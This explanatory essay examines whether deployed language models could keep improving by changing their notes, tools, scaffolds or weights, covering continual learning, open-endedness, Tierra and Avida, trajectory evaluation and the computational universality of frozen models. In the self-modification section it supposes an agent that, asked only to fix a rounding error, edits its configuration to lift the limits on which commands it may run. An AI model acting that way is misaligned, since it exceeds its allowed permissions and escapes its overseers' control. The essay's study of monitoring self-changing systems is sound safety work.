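# Whether deployed language models could gain general abilities by modifying themselves

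## What can change in a language model after it is deployed

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such networks. A company normally trains a model over weeks or months before deploying it, and the network then stays the same. The system around the network continues to change as it keeps notes on users and saves programs it has written. In a few cases, the system also uses what happens during deployment to update the network. Researchers disagree about whether such a system could keep gaining general capabilities, meaning abilities that carry over to many kinds of tasks beyond those on which it gained them, and whether this could happen without anyone planning it. Both questions depend on what can change after training and which part of the system changes.

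### Training, weights and the forward pass

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one unit in the network influences another, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. The weights start out random. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion of them.

Training sets their values. A program feeds the network a stretch of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns every token in its vocabulary (perhaps 50,000 of them) a probability of coming next. The program then looks at which token really came next and computes a penalty. If w stands for all the weights together, the penalty is

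L(w) = −log p(true next token | text so far, w)

This is zero when the network gave the true token a probability of one, and it grows as that probability falls. The program then works out in which direction to nudge each weight so that L shrinks, and takes a small step that way:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here the gradient, ∇L(w), is a list of slopes, one per weight, and η is the step size. Llama 3's developers repeated this step over about 15 trillion tokens. Later stages of training use the same kind of step with a different signal. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025 that predicting text gives the network a signal at every token, while reinforcement learning often gives it only one at the end of a long attempt, like the result of a chess game.

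Using the model requires only the forward pass of training. The input tokens become lists of numbers, each layer of the network combines those lists using its weights, and the last layer gives probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes roughly a thousand forward passes. The weights stay constant throughout. There is no true next token to compare the prediction with, so no penalty is calculated and no update is made. The weights are exactly the same after the model processes a whole textbook, or after a user praises or corrects its answer.

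During a conversation, the text available to the model changes. The model can take into account only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and it stores internal results for the tokens already there (the KV cache) to use when processing later ones. If material in the window makes the model better at a task, that is called in-context learning. The window empties when the session ends, so the model doesn't remember the conversation later.

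### Five places where a change can last

A persistent update is a change made during deployment that still affects behaviour in later sessions. A deployed system can store such an update in five places.

- The weights. The code editor Cursor has an autocomplete model, Tab, that keeps training on which of its suggested edits programmers accept, at more than 400 million requests a day, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*.
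- The context. A user reopens last week's conversation and the old text goes back into the window, corrections included. This lasts only as long as somebody keeps the transcript.
- External memory, which means notes or records kept outside the model and read back into its context. Claude's memory of a user is a separate database of this kind.
- The scaffold, or harness: the program that calls the model, gives it tools and manages its memory. An example is a new rule that makes the model draft a plan before it writes any code.
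- The tools. An agent writes a script on Monday to search a company's log files and calls it again on Friday.

Only the first of these changes the network itself. The other four change what goes into it or what happens to its output, so a system built on a frozen-weight model, one whose weights never change after training, can still behave quite differently after a few months. What such a model can achieve is a separate question from what becomes possible when the weights can change, and the evidence for the two is very different.

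### A coding agent's month

Suppose a small firm sets a coding agent to work on its billing software. The firm is imaginary but the mechanisms are ordinary.

On day 1 the agent reads forty files and assumes that the database stores amounts in dollars. An engineer tells it that they are in cents, and it gets this right for the rest of the day. The correction exists only in the context window and the KV cache, so it is lost when the session closes, and the agent makes the same mistake the next morning. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described the same problem when writing essays with a model. Its suggestions became good after he had rewritten a few paragraphs, but that improvement was lost by the end of the session.

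On day 3 the session outgrows the context window. In a step known as compaction, the scaffold has the model write a summary and keeps only that. Anything the summary leaves out is lost, even if nobody meant to delete it. Patel saw Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, undo an optimisation they had worked out together because the summary had left out the reason for it.

On day 5 the agent writes a file in the project folder noting that amounts are in cents and that the old tax module should be left alone. The scaffold loads this file at the start of every session. The firm can now delete any session and lose little, but if it deletes the file, the day 1 mistake comes back. *Prosaic Continual Learning* says that such notes work the same way as compaction summaries, and that how useful they are depends on the model that reads them. Newer models use them better. Kimi K2.5 tended to use any note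 at the top of its context, whether or not it was relevant.

On day 10, the agent writes and saves a script that rebuilds the test database. If the script were deleted, the agent would have to spend time writing it again, but it could do so because the ability to write such a script was already in its weights.

On day 16 the engineer lets the agent edit its own configuration, and the agent adds a rule that makes the scaffold run the test suite after each change and return any failures to the model. The scaffold runs the tests every time, whereas a note works only if the model follows it. The rule is stored in a configuration file, so if someone restores the old file, broken patches start reaching the engineer again the same day.

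On day 22 the vendor replaces the model with a newer one, which changes the weights for every customer at once. The new model receives the notes, script and rule, which it did not help write. If the vendor withdraws the old model, the firm cannot restore the old behaviour from its own files.

On day 27 an engineer pays to have a LoRA adapter trained on the month's accepted patches. The adapter is a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour without changing the original weights. Google sells such tuning for its Gemini models. According to Transformer, an adapter needs about as much memory as one short phone video. Removing the adapter restores the base model's original behaviour, and the firm can train another if it kept the patches.

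If the firm wipes all of this on day 31, the only changes left are one vendor upgrade and the tidier billing code, which every later session will read.

### Self-modification, and who asked for it

Self-modification is a persistent update that the system itself chose or wrote. The vendor's new model and the engineer's adapter are instead changes by a developer or user, because people decided on both and ran the training.

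The notes, the script and the testing rule pass this test, but the agent made them because people had built it or told it to do so. The scaffold's developers provided a notes file with instructions for using it, and the engineer gave the agent access to the configuration. In most published work on "self-improving" agents, the system likewise writes the changes through a process that people set up.

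Spontaneous self-modification is a change that no developer or user designed or asked for. Suppose the agent is told only to fix a rounding error but edits its configuration to lift the limit on which commands it may run, and the edit is still in force a week later. The file and the mechanism are the same as on day 16, but this time nobody asked for the change. The file alone therefore isn't enough to classify the change; people also need to know what was built and what was requested. Some cases are doubtful, such as when an engineer writes "do whatever makes you faster" and the agent does something nobody foresaw. That change is surprising, but somebody did ask for it.

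News coverage also often blurs the difference between a deployed model changing itself and a model helping to build a new one. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Kaitlyn Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reported that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August 2026, up from none in February. "Leading" meant completing most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. This work may greatly affect the pace of AI, but it produces a new model, and the company decides whether to train and release it. The Claude already in use does not change. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 30 November that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding but could be capable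 of it soon.

### The dispute over learning on the job

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge or skill during deployment while keeping what was known before. In June 2025 Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem", based on his own experience. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and pick clips, and they did these tasks at about five out of ten and never improved. He argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures. He compared prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next one written instructions. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn a white-collar job the way a person does.

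He also thought that if the problem were solved, copies of one model could work in every job at once and pool what they learned, and that such a system might become a superintelligence quite quickly with no further advance in algorithms. This possibility is the strongest reason to care about where lasting changes can be stored.

Anthropic's researchers were more optimistic. In May 2025, Sholto Douglas told the Dwarkesh Podcast that learning on the job would start to appear over the next year or two. He left open whether text memory would be enough or the weights would have to change for each use. He also thought user feedback could be hard to interpret, because when Claude's code is 90% right he sometimes closes the suggestion and copies out the part he wants, which a training program could easily misclassify as a rejection. That August, Amodei said there was some evidence that continual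 learning was less difficult than it seems, and Douglas later predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 (both quoted in Transformer).

By February 2026 Amodei was arguing that continual learning might not be needed. He told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that broad training plus in-context learning could be enough, or at least provide most of what is needed. He compared in-context learning to human learning on the job, but said it was weaker and shorter-lived, though a million tokens is days or weeks of human reading. He still saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. His best example was coding, where few users complain that Claude hasn't spent a year at the company. Patel objected that a codebase is a written memory most jobs don't have. Amodei replied that this concedes his main point, that reading can replace six months of learning when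 the material is available to read. Their disagreement then depends on how much of an experienced worker's knowledge could be written down, and neither of them had a measurement of that.

Patel has also changed his view of continuous learning, which in 2025 he saw no obvious way to fit into these models. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that December, he expected labs to release something called continuous learning in 2026, with human-level learning perhaps another five to ten years off. By June 2026 he no longer thought architecture was the main bottleneck. He described a possible end of 2027 in which a model works alongside someone for a week and, after approval, trains what it learned into its weights. He still thinks the learning has to reach the weights, and in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay he argues this partly from memory use. Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes in its KV cache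 for each token it reads, but only 0.075 bits in its weights for each token of training text, a ratio of some 35 million. Context therefore keeps far more detail, but the memory it needs can't keep growing across years of work and millions of users.

In a more recent interview, recorded in August 2026 and published in Chinese translation in Huxiu's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026), Douglas said that he now gives models a day or two of independent work, whereas eighteen months earlier he wrote nearly every line himself. That is a large gain, but it doesn't require a deployed model to change its weights. Others still consider continual learning an open problem. When Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked why superintelligence might not have arrived by 2036, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said that unsolved continual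 learning was part of the most likely explanation, though he thought such a delay unlikely.

Language model products in late 2026 mostly store what they learn as text. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that most chat platforms now have some form of written memory. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* also describes memory as files that a scaffold injects into the context. It considers this clumsy, because Claude will end an answer about fruit flies by relating it to the user's job search. Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* counts more than 20 startups whose core business involves some form of learning from use. It describes saved memories and revised instructions, with a person approving changes, as spreading well ahead of routine weight updates. Cursor Tab does update its weights, but it learns a single narrow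 skill from all its users. As of June, Patel knew of no model that learned different things for different users. These accounts come from outside observers, and companies could be doing more in private. On the public evidence, though, Douglas's forecast for 2026 looks too early, while the year or two that Amodei forecast has not yet passed.

Part of the delay is technical, since training on new material can damage old abilities (catastrophic forgetting). Another part is the expense of updating a model often, or separately for each user, which Infinite Faculty mentions. Gradient Flow puts more weight on trust, because a firm would need to know that it could detect poisoned feedback and roll back a bad update. Companies also test a model's safety before release on the assumption that its weights won't change afterwards. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* argues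 that if the weights kept changing, the results would describe the model only as it was on the day of the test. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of a frozen model that accumulates notes and tools no tester has seen.

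## What open-ended improvement means and how it would show

A deployed system can change for years without improving, and it can get much better at one job without becoming more capable in general. Judging whether a language model could improve without limit therefore requires a definition of a process that never stops producing new results, and a way to tell general capability from narrower gains. Artificial life researchers, who study populations of evolving computer programs, have worked on endless novelty since about 1990. Several of their systems seemed at first able to produce it, but then levelled off.

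### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if an observer finds what it produces both novel and learnable.

The system produces a sequence of artifacts, X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. These could be research papers, programs or successive versions of a game-playing agent. An observer who has seen the first t artifacts predicts a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is the average loss over any randomness in the artifacts. The system is novel if

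for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words, suppose the observer stops learning at time t. However hard some future artifact is to predict, a harder one comes later. The system is learnable if

for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

This time the artifact stays the same and the observer sees more of the history before predicting it. The prediction has to improve. Some invented losses show both conditions at once:

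| Artifacts seen so far | Loss on artifact 5 | Loss on artifact 6 | Loss on artifact 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

The losses rise from left to right, which shows novelty, and fall from top to bottom, which shows learnability. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student reading another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but each paper would help the student predict the next.

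Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is observing it and for how long. Someone who already knew perfect play in Go would find nothing novel in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, while an average player would eventually stop being able to learn from it. AdA, a DeepMind agent that practises in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, kept surprising people for about a month of training before the novelty began to plateau. Hughes and colleagues therefore call it finitely open-ended, with a horizon of a month. They reserve "infinitely open-ended" for a system that would remain open-ended over any length of time, which nobody can observe directly.

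The learnability condition is strict. It fails if even one extra artifact doesn't help the observer predict a later one, so the same researchers suggest a looser version in which such failures only have to be unlikely. The novelty condition doesn't require losses to rise at any minimum rate. Losses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on rise forever without reaching 1, so a system could qualify even though each increase is smaller than the one before.

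Hughes and colleagues argue that a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for any observer who can model that dataset. The network could learn the data, so the observer can too, and eventually nothing the model produces is surprising. People can't hold that much text in their heads, so the model may look open-ended to them for a long time. The argument's proponents point out two gaps in it. First, companies retrain models on new data, some of it from the models' own use, although training on model output risks model collapse, a gradual loss of quality and variety. Second, a model's output depends on its context, which could in principle let it recombine ideas endlessly if something outside the model checks which results are valid.

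A system could pass the test without gaining general abilities. AlphaGo's successive versions count as open-ended for human experts, but AlphaGo can only play Go.

### Where artificial evolution levelled off

Evolution on Earth has produced new forms for about four billion years, which makes it the obvious model for an open-ended process. It needs individuals to differ (variation), to pass on their differences (inheritance), and to leave more or fewer offspring because of them (selection). A shared notes file could meet all three conditions. Agents edit it in different ways, later sessions load the edited file, and a scaffold selects edits by keeping only those that raise a test score. But meeting these conditions guarantees only that evolution happens, not that it keeps producing anything new.

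Tierra was an early attempt to produce open-ended evolution in a computer. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) put a single program of 80 instructions, which could only copy itself, into a memory with room for 60,000. Random errors produced all the later programs, which competed for memory and processor time. One flipped bit could make a program measure its own length wrongly, so that it copied only its first 45 instructions and left out the copying code. The short offspring were parasites that reproduced by running a neighbour's copying code. Ray then found programs that resisted these parasites, parasites that got around the resistance, and hyper-parasites that captured a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves.

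Ray called this open-ended evolution, but his longer runs look less promising. Programs stayed near 80 instructions for a long time, jumped to between 400 and 800, and stayed there. When Ray rewarded size directly, growth usually stopped in the upper hundreds, though in one run programs passed 23,000 instructions. Length is also a poor measure of progress. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish estimated how much of each program affected its behaviour towards other programs. The figure was about 70 instructions for the 80-instruction ancestor, but about 34 for a 397-instruction program that appeared 3.3 billion instructions into the run. Standish found no growth in complexity over the 6-billion-instruction run, but allowed that a longer run might differ.

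Avida, a later system inspired by Tierra, gave its programs extra processing time for performing logic functions. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues rewarded nine of these functions, with the largest reward for the hardest, EQU, which compares two strings bit by bit. Of 50 populations, 23 evolved EQU by building on simpler functions, which worked only because the simpler functions also earned rewards. In one population, a mutation that cut reproductive success by more than half turned out to be necessary for EQU, which appeared at the next step. A scaffold that keeps only immediate improvements to an agent would discard a change like that.

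By the end, the leading program in that population performed all nine functions, which left no further rewards to earn. Standish describes the general problem as programs rapidly using up the possibilities of a simple environment. Hughes and colleagues think AdA had much the same problem, though they also blame the size of its network. Adding rivals makes the environment richer. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Avida's hosts evolved alongside parasites that infected them by performing the same functions, but there were still only nine functions. A language-model agent's supply of tasks and checks is the equivalent of Avida's reward list.

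Open-endedness has been difficult to measure. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) tracked how long each new type of organism persisted, reasoning that useful innovations last. To see how much persistence was due to luck in Echo, an artificial ecosystem, they ran a "shadow" population in which survival was random. Adaptive activity stayed bounded in Echo but kept growing in the fossil record. Then Maley, in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, built toy models that also showed unbounded activity, and concluded from their "underwhelming success" that the test was missing something. In *The MODES Toolbox*, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019) agreed that the test was fairly easy to pass and reported a consensus that nobody was close to building a fully open-ended system. They preferred to treat open-endedness as a matter of degree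 and to measure change, novelty, complexity and ecological diversity separately.

Language models improved the source of variation in this process. Random changes to ordinary code nearly always break it, which is why Ray had to design a special programming language for Tierra. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman and colleagues used a language model to propose the changes instead. The model had learned from records of programmers' edits, so its changes resembled ones a person might make. The programs described simple two-dimensional walking robots, and a simulator measured how well they moved. The process produced hundreds of thousands of working programs in a domain that the model had not seen in training. The researchers then trained a new model on these programs, and it could design a walker to suit a particular terrain.

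This is an early example of a language model helping to generate the data for new abilities. The researchers still chose the domain, supplied the simulator and ran the training, and the new ability was narrow. Later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine apply a similar search to the agents' own code.

### General capability and things that resemble it

The imaginary firm's billing agent made several lasting gains, but none is clearly a general capability, which would carry over to many other kinds of task.

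The agent's note that amounts are in cents is a stored fact, and its script for rebuilding the test database is an adaptation to one task. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes capabilities, such as planning several steps ahead, from stored facts, such as a customer's billing record. It also distinguishes capabilities from tools and permissions, since an agent with a new password can do more without being more capable.

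The rule to run the test suite after every change is harder to classify. It might help with every coding job the agent gets. But the model could already repair a broken patch once it saw the error message, so the rule mostly makes better use of an ability it had. One way to check is to give a fresh copy of the model a few lines of general advice and plenty of time. If it does as well as the experienced system, the experience added little.

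For a system with frozen weights, the line between gaining a new ability and drawing out an existing one is blurry. Everything the system has learned is in its notes, tools and scaffold, so a fresh copy that receives all of them is equivalent to the experienced system. How much of this material a copy needs to perform as well helps distinguish the two cases. If ten lines of advice are enough, the ability was already there. Needing hundreds of pages of methods that the system worked out for itself is much better evidence that it built something new.

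### Signs of general improvement

A system that was improving in general, and might go on doing so, would show four measurable signs:

- It gets better at families of tasks it has never practised. New questions about a familiar database don't count.
- It keeps its old abilities.
- It learns new kinds of task faster than it used to, because of what it has already learned.
- Its gains don't level off.

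The comparison also has to separate learning from initial strength. Continual Learning Bench, a benchmark Asawa (2026) presents in the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, does this by running each system twice. In one run the system keeps its memory between tasks, and in the other the testers wipe it. The difference between the two scores is the gain. A strong model that cannot learn can have the highest total score and a gain of zero.

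In the first results, plain in-context learning, which leaves past experience in the context window, beat more elaborate and expensive memory systems. Asawa grants that longer sequences of tasks might change this. The benchmark gives the tasks in each sequence something in common, such as the same unfamiliar database, so that a system can learn from one task to the next. This makes it a good test of adaptation, but a large gain on it wouldn't show that the system had become better at anything outside the domain.

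Suppose two systems spend a year answering questions about company databases. Every four months, testers pause the systems' learning and score them on four things. The scores are invented.

| System and test | Start | Month 4 | Month 8 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: database questions (practised) | 50 | 74 | 82 | 83 |
| A: contract review (never practised) | 40 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| A: school mathematics (old ability) | 90 | 89 | 90 | 89 |
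| A: examples needed to learn a new kind of task | 60 | 61 | 59 | 60 |
| B: database questions (practised) | 50 | 66 | 75 | 81 |
| B: contract review (never practised) | 40 | 47 | 55 | 62 |
| B: school mathematics (old ability) | 90 | 90 | 89 | 90 |
| B: examples needed to learn a new kind of task | 60 | 48 | 37 | 29 |

The last test uses a different task each time, chosen so that a fresh copy of either system would need about 60 examples to reach a passing score.

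System A has adapted to databases. It gained 33 points on database questions but only one on contract review, and it learns new tasks no faster than before. System B gained 31 points on database questions and 22 on contract review, which it hadn't practised, and it now needs fewer than half as many examples to learn something new. A company that looked only at database questions would prefer System A.

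B's 22-point gain may come from a single good habit, such as rereading its answers, that helps with everything. If a fresh copy told to follow the same habit scores 60 on contract review, 20 of the 22 points came from making better use of existing abilities. The testers should also read B's notes, in case it had already seen the contracts.

B's gains on contract review were 7, 8 and 7 points, so it did not plateau within the year, though it could still do so in month 13. No score can rise above 100, so B's score on this test will eventually level off even if B never stops improving. To detect further improvement, the testers would have to keep adding harder and less familiar tasks, which is expensive and makes scores from different years difficult to compare.

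### Three test cases

A program that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has no general capability, even though its text never repeats itself for long and might seem endlessly novel. Once an observer has worked out that every token is equally likely, the average loss on future tokens is −log(1/50,000), or about 10.8 using natural logarithms. It doesn't rise for later tokens or fall with further study. Hughes and colleagues make the same point about a television showing static. They also consider a television that keeps switching to random, unrelated channels, which stays surprising but isn't learnable, because past channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

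Over a single long chat, in-context learning may make a model better at a task by message 200 than it was at message 1, and someone reading along may find the discussion surprising and instructive. Such a chat is at best finitely open-ended, because the context window has a limit. Performance can also fall well before the chat reaches that limit, because models often get worse at using very long contexts. Unless someone saves the text, any improvement ends with the chat.

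Now suppose a hundred agents share one notes file. What one agent learns can help the others later, and the gains last. If the agents all work on one company's database, they will run out of things to discover about it. Hughes and colleagues describe the same limit for someone reading every Wikipedia article on a narrow subject. Their reader of a broad subject forgets earlier material instead. Someone who no longer remembers what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule. Agents would have a similar difficulty once the file outgrew what they could load, unless they could reliably find the right notes. The agents would have persistent updates and, with a good filter on edits, all the conditions for evolution. To show general improvement, they would also need to do better on work that the notes don't cover.

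### Testing how a system changes

Pre-release tests go out of date once a system starts learning in use, so Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should study its whole trajectory. In their description, the system has an internal state z, which includes its memories and weights, and its output for an input x is drawn from the probability distribution p(· | z, x). One set of tests covers every user if z never changes, but if z depends on each user's history, two copies that were identical on release can give different answers to the same question.

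Trajectories also matter because tendencies can change along with abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that began mentioning goblins more often after training rewarded a "Nerdy" personality, and models that became broadly misaligned after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Both effects came from training that people chose to run. The researchers expect learning during deployment to have similar side effects, which is plausible but still mostly an extrapolation.

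They propose that evaluators put many copies of a system through long series of sessions in a sandbox. Evaluators would write some of the inputs, simulated users would supply others, and in some runs the system would choose its own. At intervals the evaluators would pause the learning and run the same tests, as with Systems A and B. They want to find out, among other things, whether a system's capabilities can grow indefinitely. The results would also help train monitors that predict how a deployed copy will change. Few such tools exist, though researchers have built a model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up in its context.

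A simpler plan would be to rerun all the tests after every update. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this feasible for a system that learns a short list of defined tasks, but not for a general-purpose one that learns separately from each user. They think filters on harmful output will remain useful but may miss a new ability or catch it too late.

Their own plan could fail in two ways. The system might be chaotic, like the weather, so that tiny differences in early experience lead to very different behaviour months later. Or it might have several stable patterns of behaviour, of which the sandbox only ever reaches one. A single example can show that either problem exists, but no number of runs without problems can rule them out. They suggest designing systems to be more predictable, for instance by limiting how much experience can build up before a check, or by pausing and reversing the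 learning when forecasts start to fail.

Tierra shows that a short observation can be misleading. In Ray's long runs, programs stayed near 80 instructions in length for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then grew at least fivefold within another one or two million. Someone who stopped watching after 170 million would have recorded a stalled system. Watching only the jump would also have misled them, because program length was stable before and after it.

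## What a model with fixed weights can compute and learn from its context

The imaginary billing agent treated amounts as dollars on day 1 and as cents on day 6 because its notes had changed, although its weights were the same on both days. With enough memory and time, a system like this could in principle compute almost anything. But measurements from 2026 are mixed on how well current models use material they have never seen before.

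### A fixed function and a changing state

Write f_w for the network, where w stands for its weights. At step t the system receives an input xₜ, such as a user's message. It also has a stored state sₜ, which covers the context window, notes, saved scripts and anything else outside the weights. One step is then

yₜ = f_w(sₜ, xₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = U(sₜ, xₜ, yₜ)

The network produces the output yₜ, and the scaffold applies a rule U to save whatever should carry over to later steps. The weights have no subscript t because they never change, but the state changes, so the same message can get a different answer later. The output can include an edit to the notes that will shape the next output.

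A computer's processor works in much the same way. Its circuits never change after it leaves the factory, but it can run a spreadsheet, a chess program or software written after it was made, because what it does next depends on what is in its memory. A model's behaviour can likewise change while its weights stay fixed.

This comparison also requires the model to have memory, and on its own it has only the context window. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of a million, the number of possible contexts is finite, at 50,000 to the power of a million. Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that this makes a deterministic language model a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states. Such a machine can't, for instance, check whether every bracket is matched in a text with unlimited nesting. A laptop is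 also finite, so the restriction matters more in theory than in practice.

### Simulating a universal computer

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a table of rules. Given the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, a rule specifies which symbol to write, which direction to move and which state comes next. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape starts with a suitable description of that machine. According to the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, a universal machine can therefore carry out any step-by-step calculation. One such machine, U₁₅,₂, has only 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1.

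Schuurmans simulated U₁₅,₂ with Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model whose weights stayed as they were. The model acted as the processor, and a dictionary that stored values under names acted as the memory. Each cycle had three steps:

1. A small program fetched the prompt for the current state and inserted the symbol from the current cell.
2. The model read the prompt, which contained an if-then rule, and output what to write, which way to move and which state came next.
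3. The program copied these values into the dictionary.

Suppose cells 42 to 44 contain 0, 0 and 1, and the machine starts at cell 42 in state A:

| Step | State | Cell | Symbol read | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 42 | 0 | write 0, move right, state B |
| 2 | B | 43 | 0 | write 1, move right, state C |
| 3 | C | 44 | 1 | write 0, move left, state E |
| 4 | E | 43 | 1 | write 1, move left, state D |

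In step 4 the model reads the 1 that it wrote in step 2, although it remembers nothing between calls.

One of the 15 states ignores the symbol, so only 29 different prompts can occur. Schuurmans tried all 29 with random sampling turned off, and the model got every one right. The simulation therefore stays correct however long it runs. Schuurmans also restricted the small program to operations that a finite automaton could perform, so that the program couldn't do the universal computation by itself. However, the method didn't work with every language model, and Schuurmans had to avoid "if-then-else" rules because the model didn't handle them reliably.

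Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, did without the dictionary. Their model reads a long string through a window two symbols wide, adds its output to the end of the string, and moves the window forward by one symbol. The string works like a circular queue whose symbols sometimes change as they move to the back. This is a Lag system, a type of computer that the logician Hao Wang described in 1963. They translated U₁₅,₂ into 2,027 rules for such a system and found a single system prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly.

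This computer is too slow to be practical. On a string of 100 symbols, moving the head one cell to the left takes 200 calls to the model, and moving it one cell to the right takes 980,400, because a marker can travel only one way round the queue. The computer also needs a modified way of generating text, because sixteen of the rules produce two symbols for a window instead of the usual one. Without them, the string could never grow. The model no longer has a separate memory, but something outside it still has to move the window and put the rules at the front of each prompt.

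### Running a program and finding one

These results show that a system with frozen weights could in principle run any program, including one that trains a second neural network from scratch. It therefore can't be ruled incapable of improvement on the grounds that some better system might run a program it cannot. Running such programs could be extremely slow, however, partly because each forward pass allows only a fixed number of sequential steps.

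The universality results are not a reason to expect any improvement. In the 2023 construction, a lookup table with 30 entries could do the language model's job. The table would be just as universal, and so would a home computer from 1980 with enough memory. Schuurmans and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that almost any language model with random weights is already a universal computer, and that training only makes its behaviour understandable to people. If they are right, universality doesn't distinguish a leading model from an untrained one.

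The hard part is finding a useful program. A hundred bits is only about a dozen characters of ordinary text, but there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings of that length, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. An agent therefore has to make good guesses about which programs to try, and needs some way of telling which ones work. Its guesses depend on what its weights already encode and on what it has stored so far. A tool that it saves now might make later searches easier, so improvement could build on itself, but the proofs don't establish whether it would.

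They also depend on knowing every prompt in advance. An agent that works for a year will meet prompts that nobody has checked. If it made one mistake in every 10,000 steps on average, its chance of completing a million steps without one would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or practically zero, so it would have to catch and correct its own errors.

### In-context learning as a change of weights

When models learn from context, they normally read a few examples and do better on the next one, without simulating a Turing machine. Some researchers explain the improvement by saying that the network in effect trains itself on the examples during the forward pass.

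The explanation relies on attention, the part of the network that brings in information from earlier tokens. For each earlier token, the network has calculated two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it stores in the KV cache. It also calculates a query for the current token. The better the query matches an earlier token's key, the more of that token's value the network adds to the result for the current token.

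In 2023 von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent, the method used in ordinary training. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, work through a version of the construction. As a small example, suppose the context contains the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and the model has to predict the partner of 4. Ordinary training would fit a line y = ωx. Starting from ω = 0, one gradient step on the squared error, with step size η, gives

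ω = η(1×2 + 2×4 + 3×6) = 28η

If η is 1/14, then ω is 2 and the prediction is 8. The attention layer gets the same answer without ever calculating ω. It multiplies the x in each example by the query, uses the result to weight that example's y, and adds everything up:

(1/14) × [(1×4)×2 + (2×4)×4 + (3×4)×6] = 8

If the pairs came from a different line, the same fixed layer would predict from that line instead. The construction needs examples in neat pairs, attention without its usual normalising step (softmax), and suitable weights, which people chose by hand in this version. Von Oswald and colleagues also found that simplified transformers, the type of network behind language models, learn to do something similar when trained on such tasks. Both the networks and the tasks are much simpler than a language model reading a manual.

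Dherin and colleagues' own result applies to any prompt and to ordinary attention. After attention, a transformer passes its result to a second part that starts by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, W. Let a be attention's output for the current token without the context, and a + δ its output with the context. The network would give the same output without the context if W changed by

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

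Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², the changed matrix gives (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ), which is what the original matrix gives with the context present. The change has rank one, meaning it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. For an 8,000 × 8,000 matrix, 16,000 numbers describe the change instead of 64 million.

Suppose W has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), a is (1, 1), and the context adds δ = (2, 0) to a. The formula then gives a ΔW with rows (2, 2) and (0, 0). Applying W to a + δ gives (6, 1), as does applying W + ΔW to a.

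The assumptions are mild. The vector a can't be zero, and the simple formula leaves out the skip connections that carry each layer's input past it. Including them requires changing a second set of numbers, the biases, and every layer needs its own patch. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends an earlier version of the result to every position in the text and to later layers. When Dherin and colleagues tried the formula on a 10-layer transformer, the results with and without the context agreed to within about 10⁻⁶.

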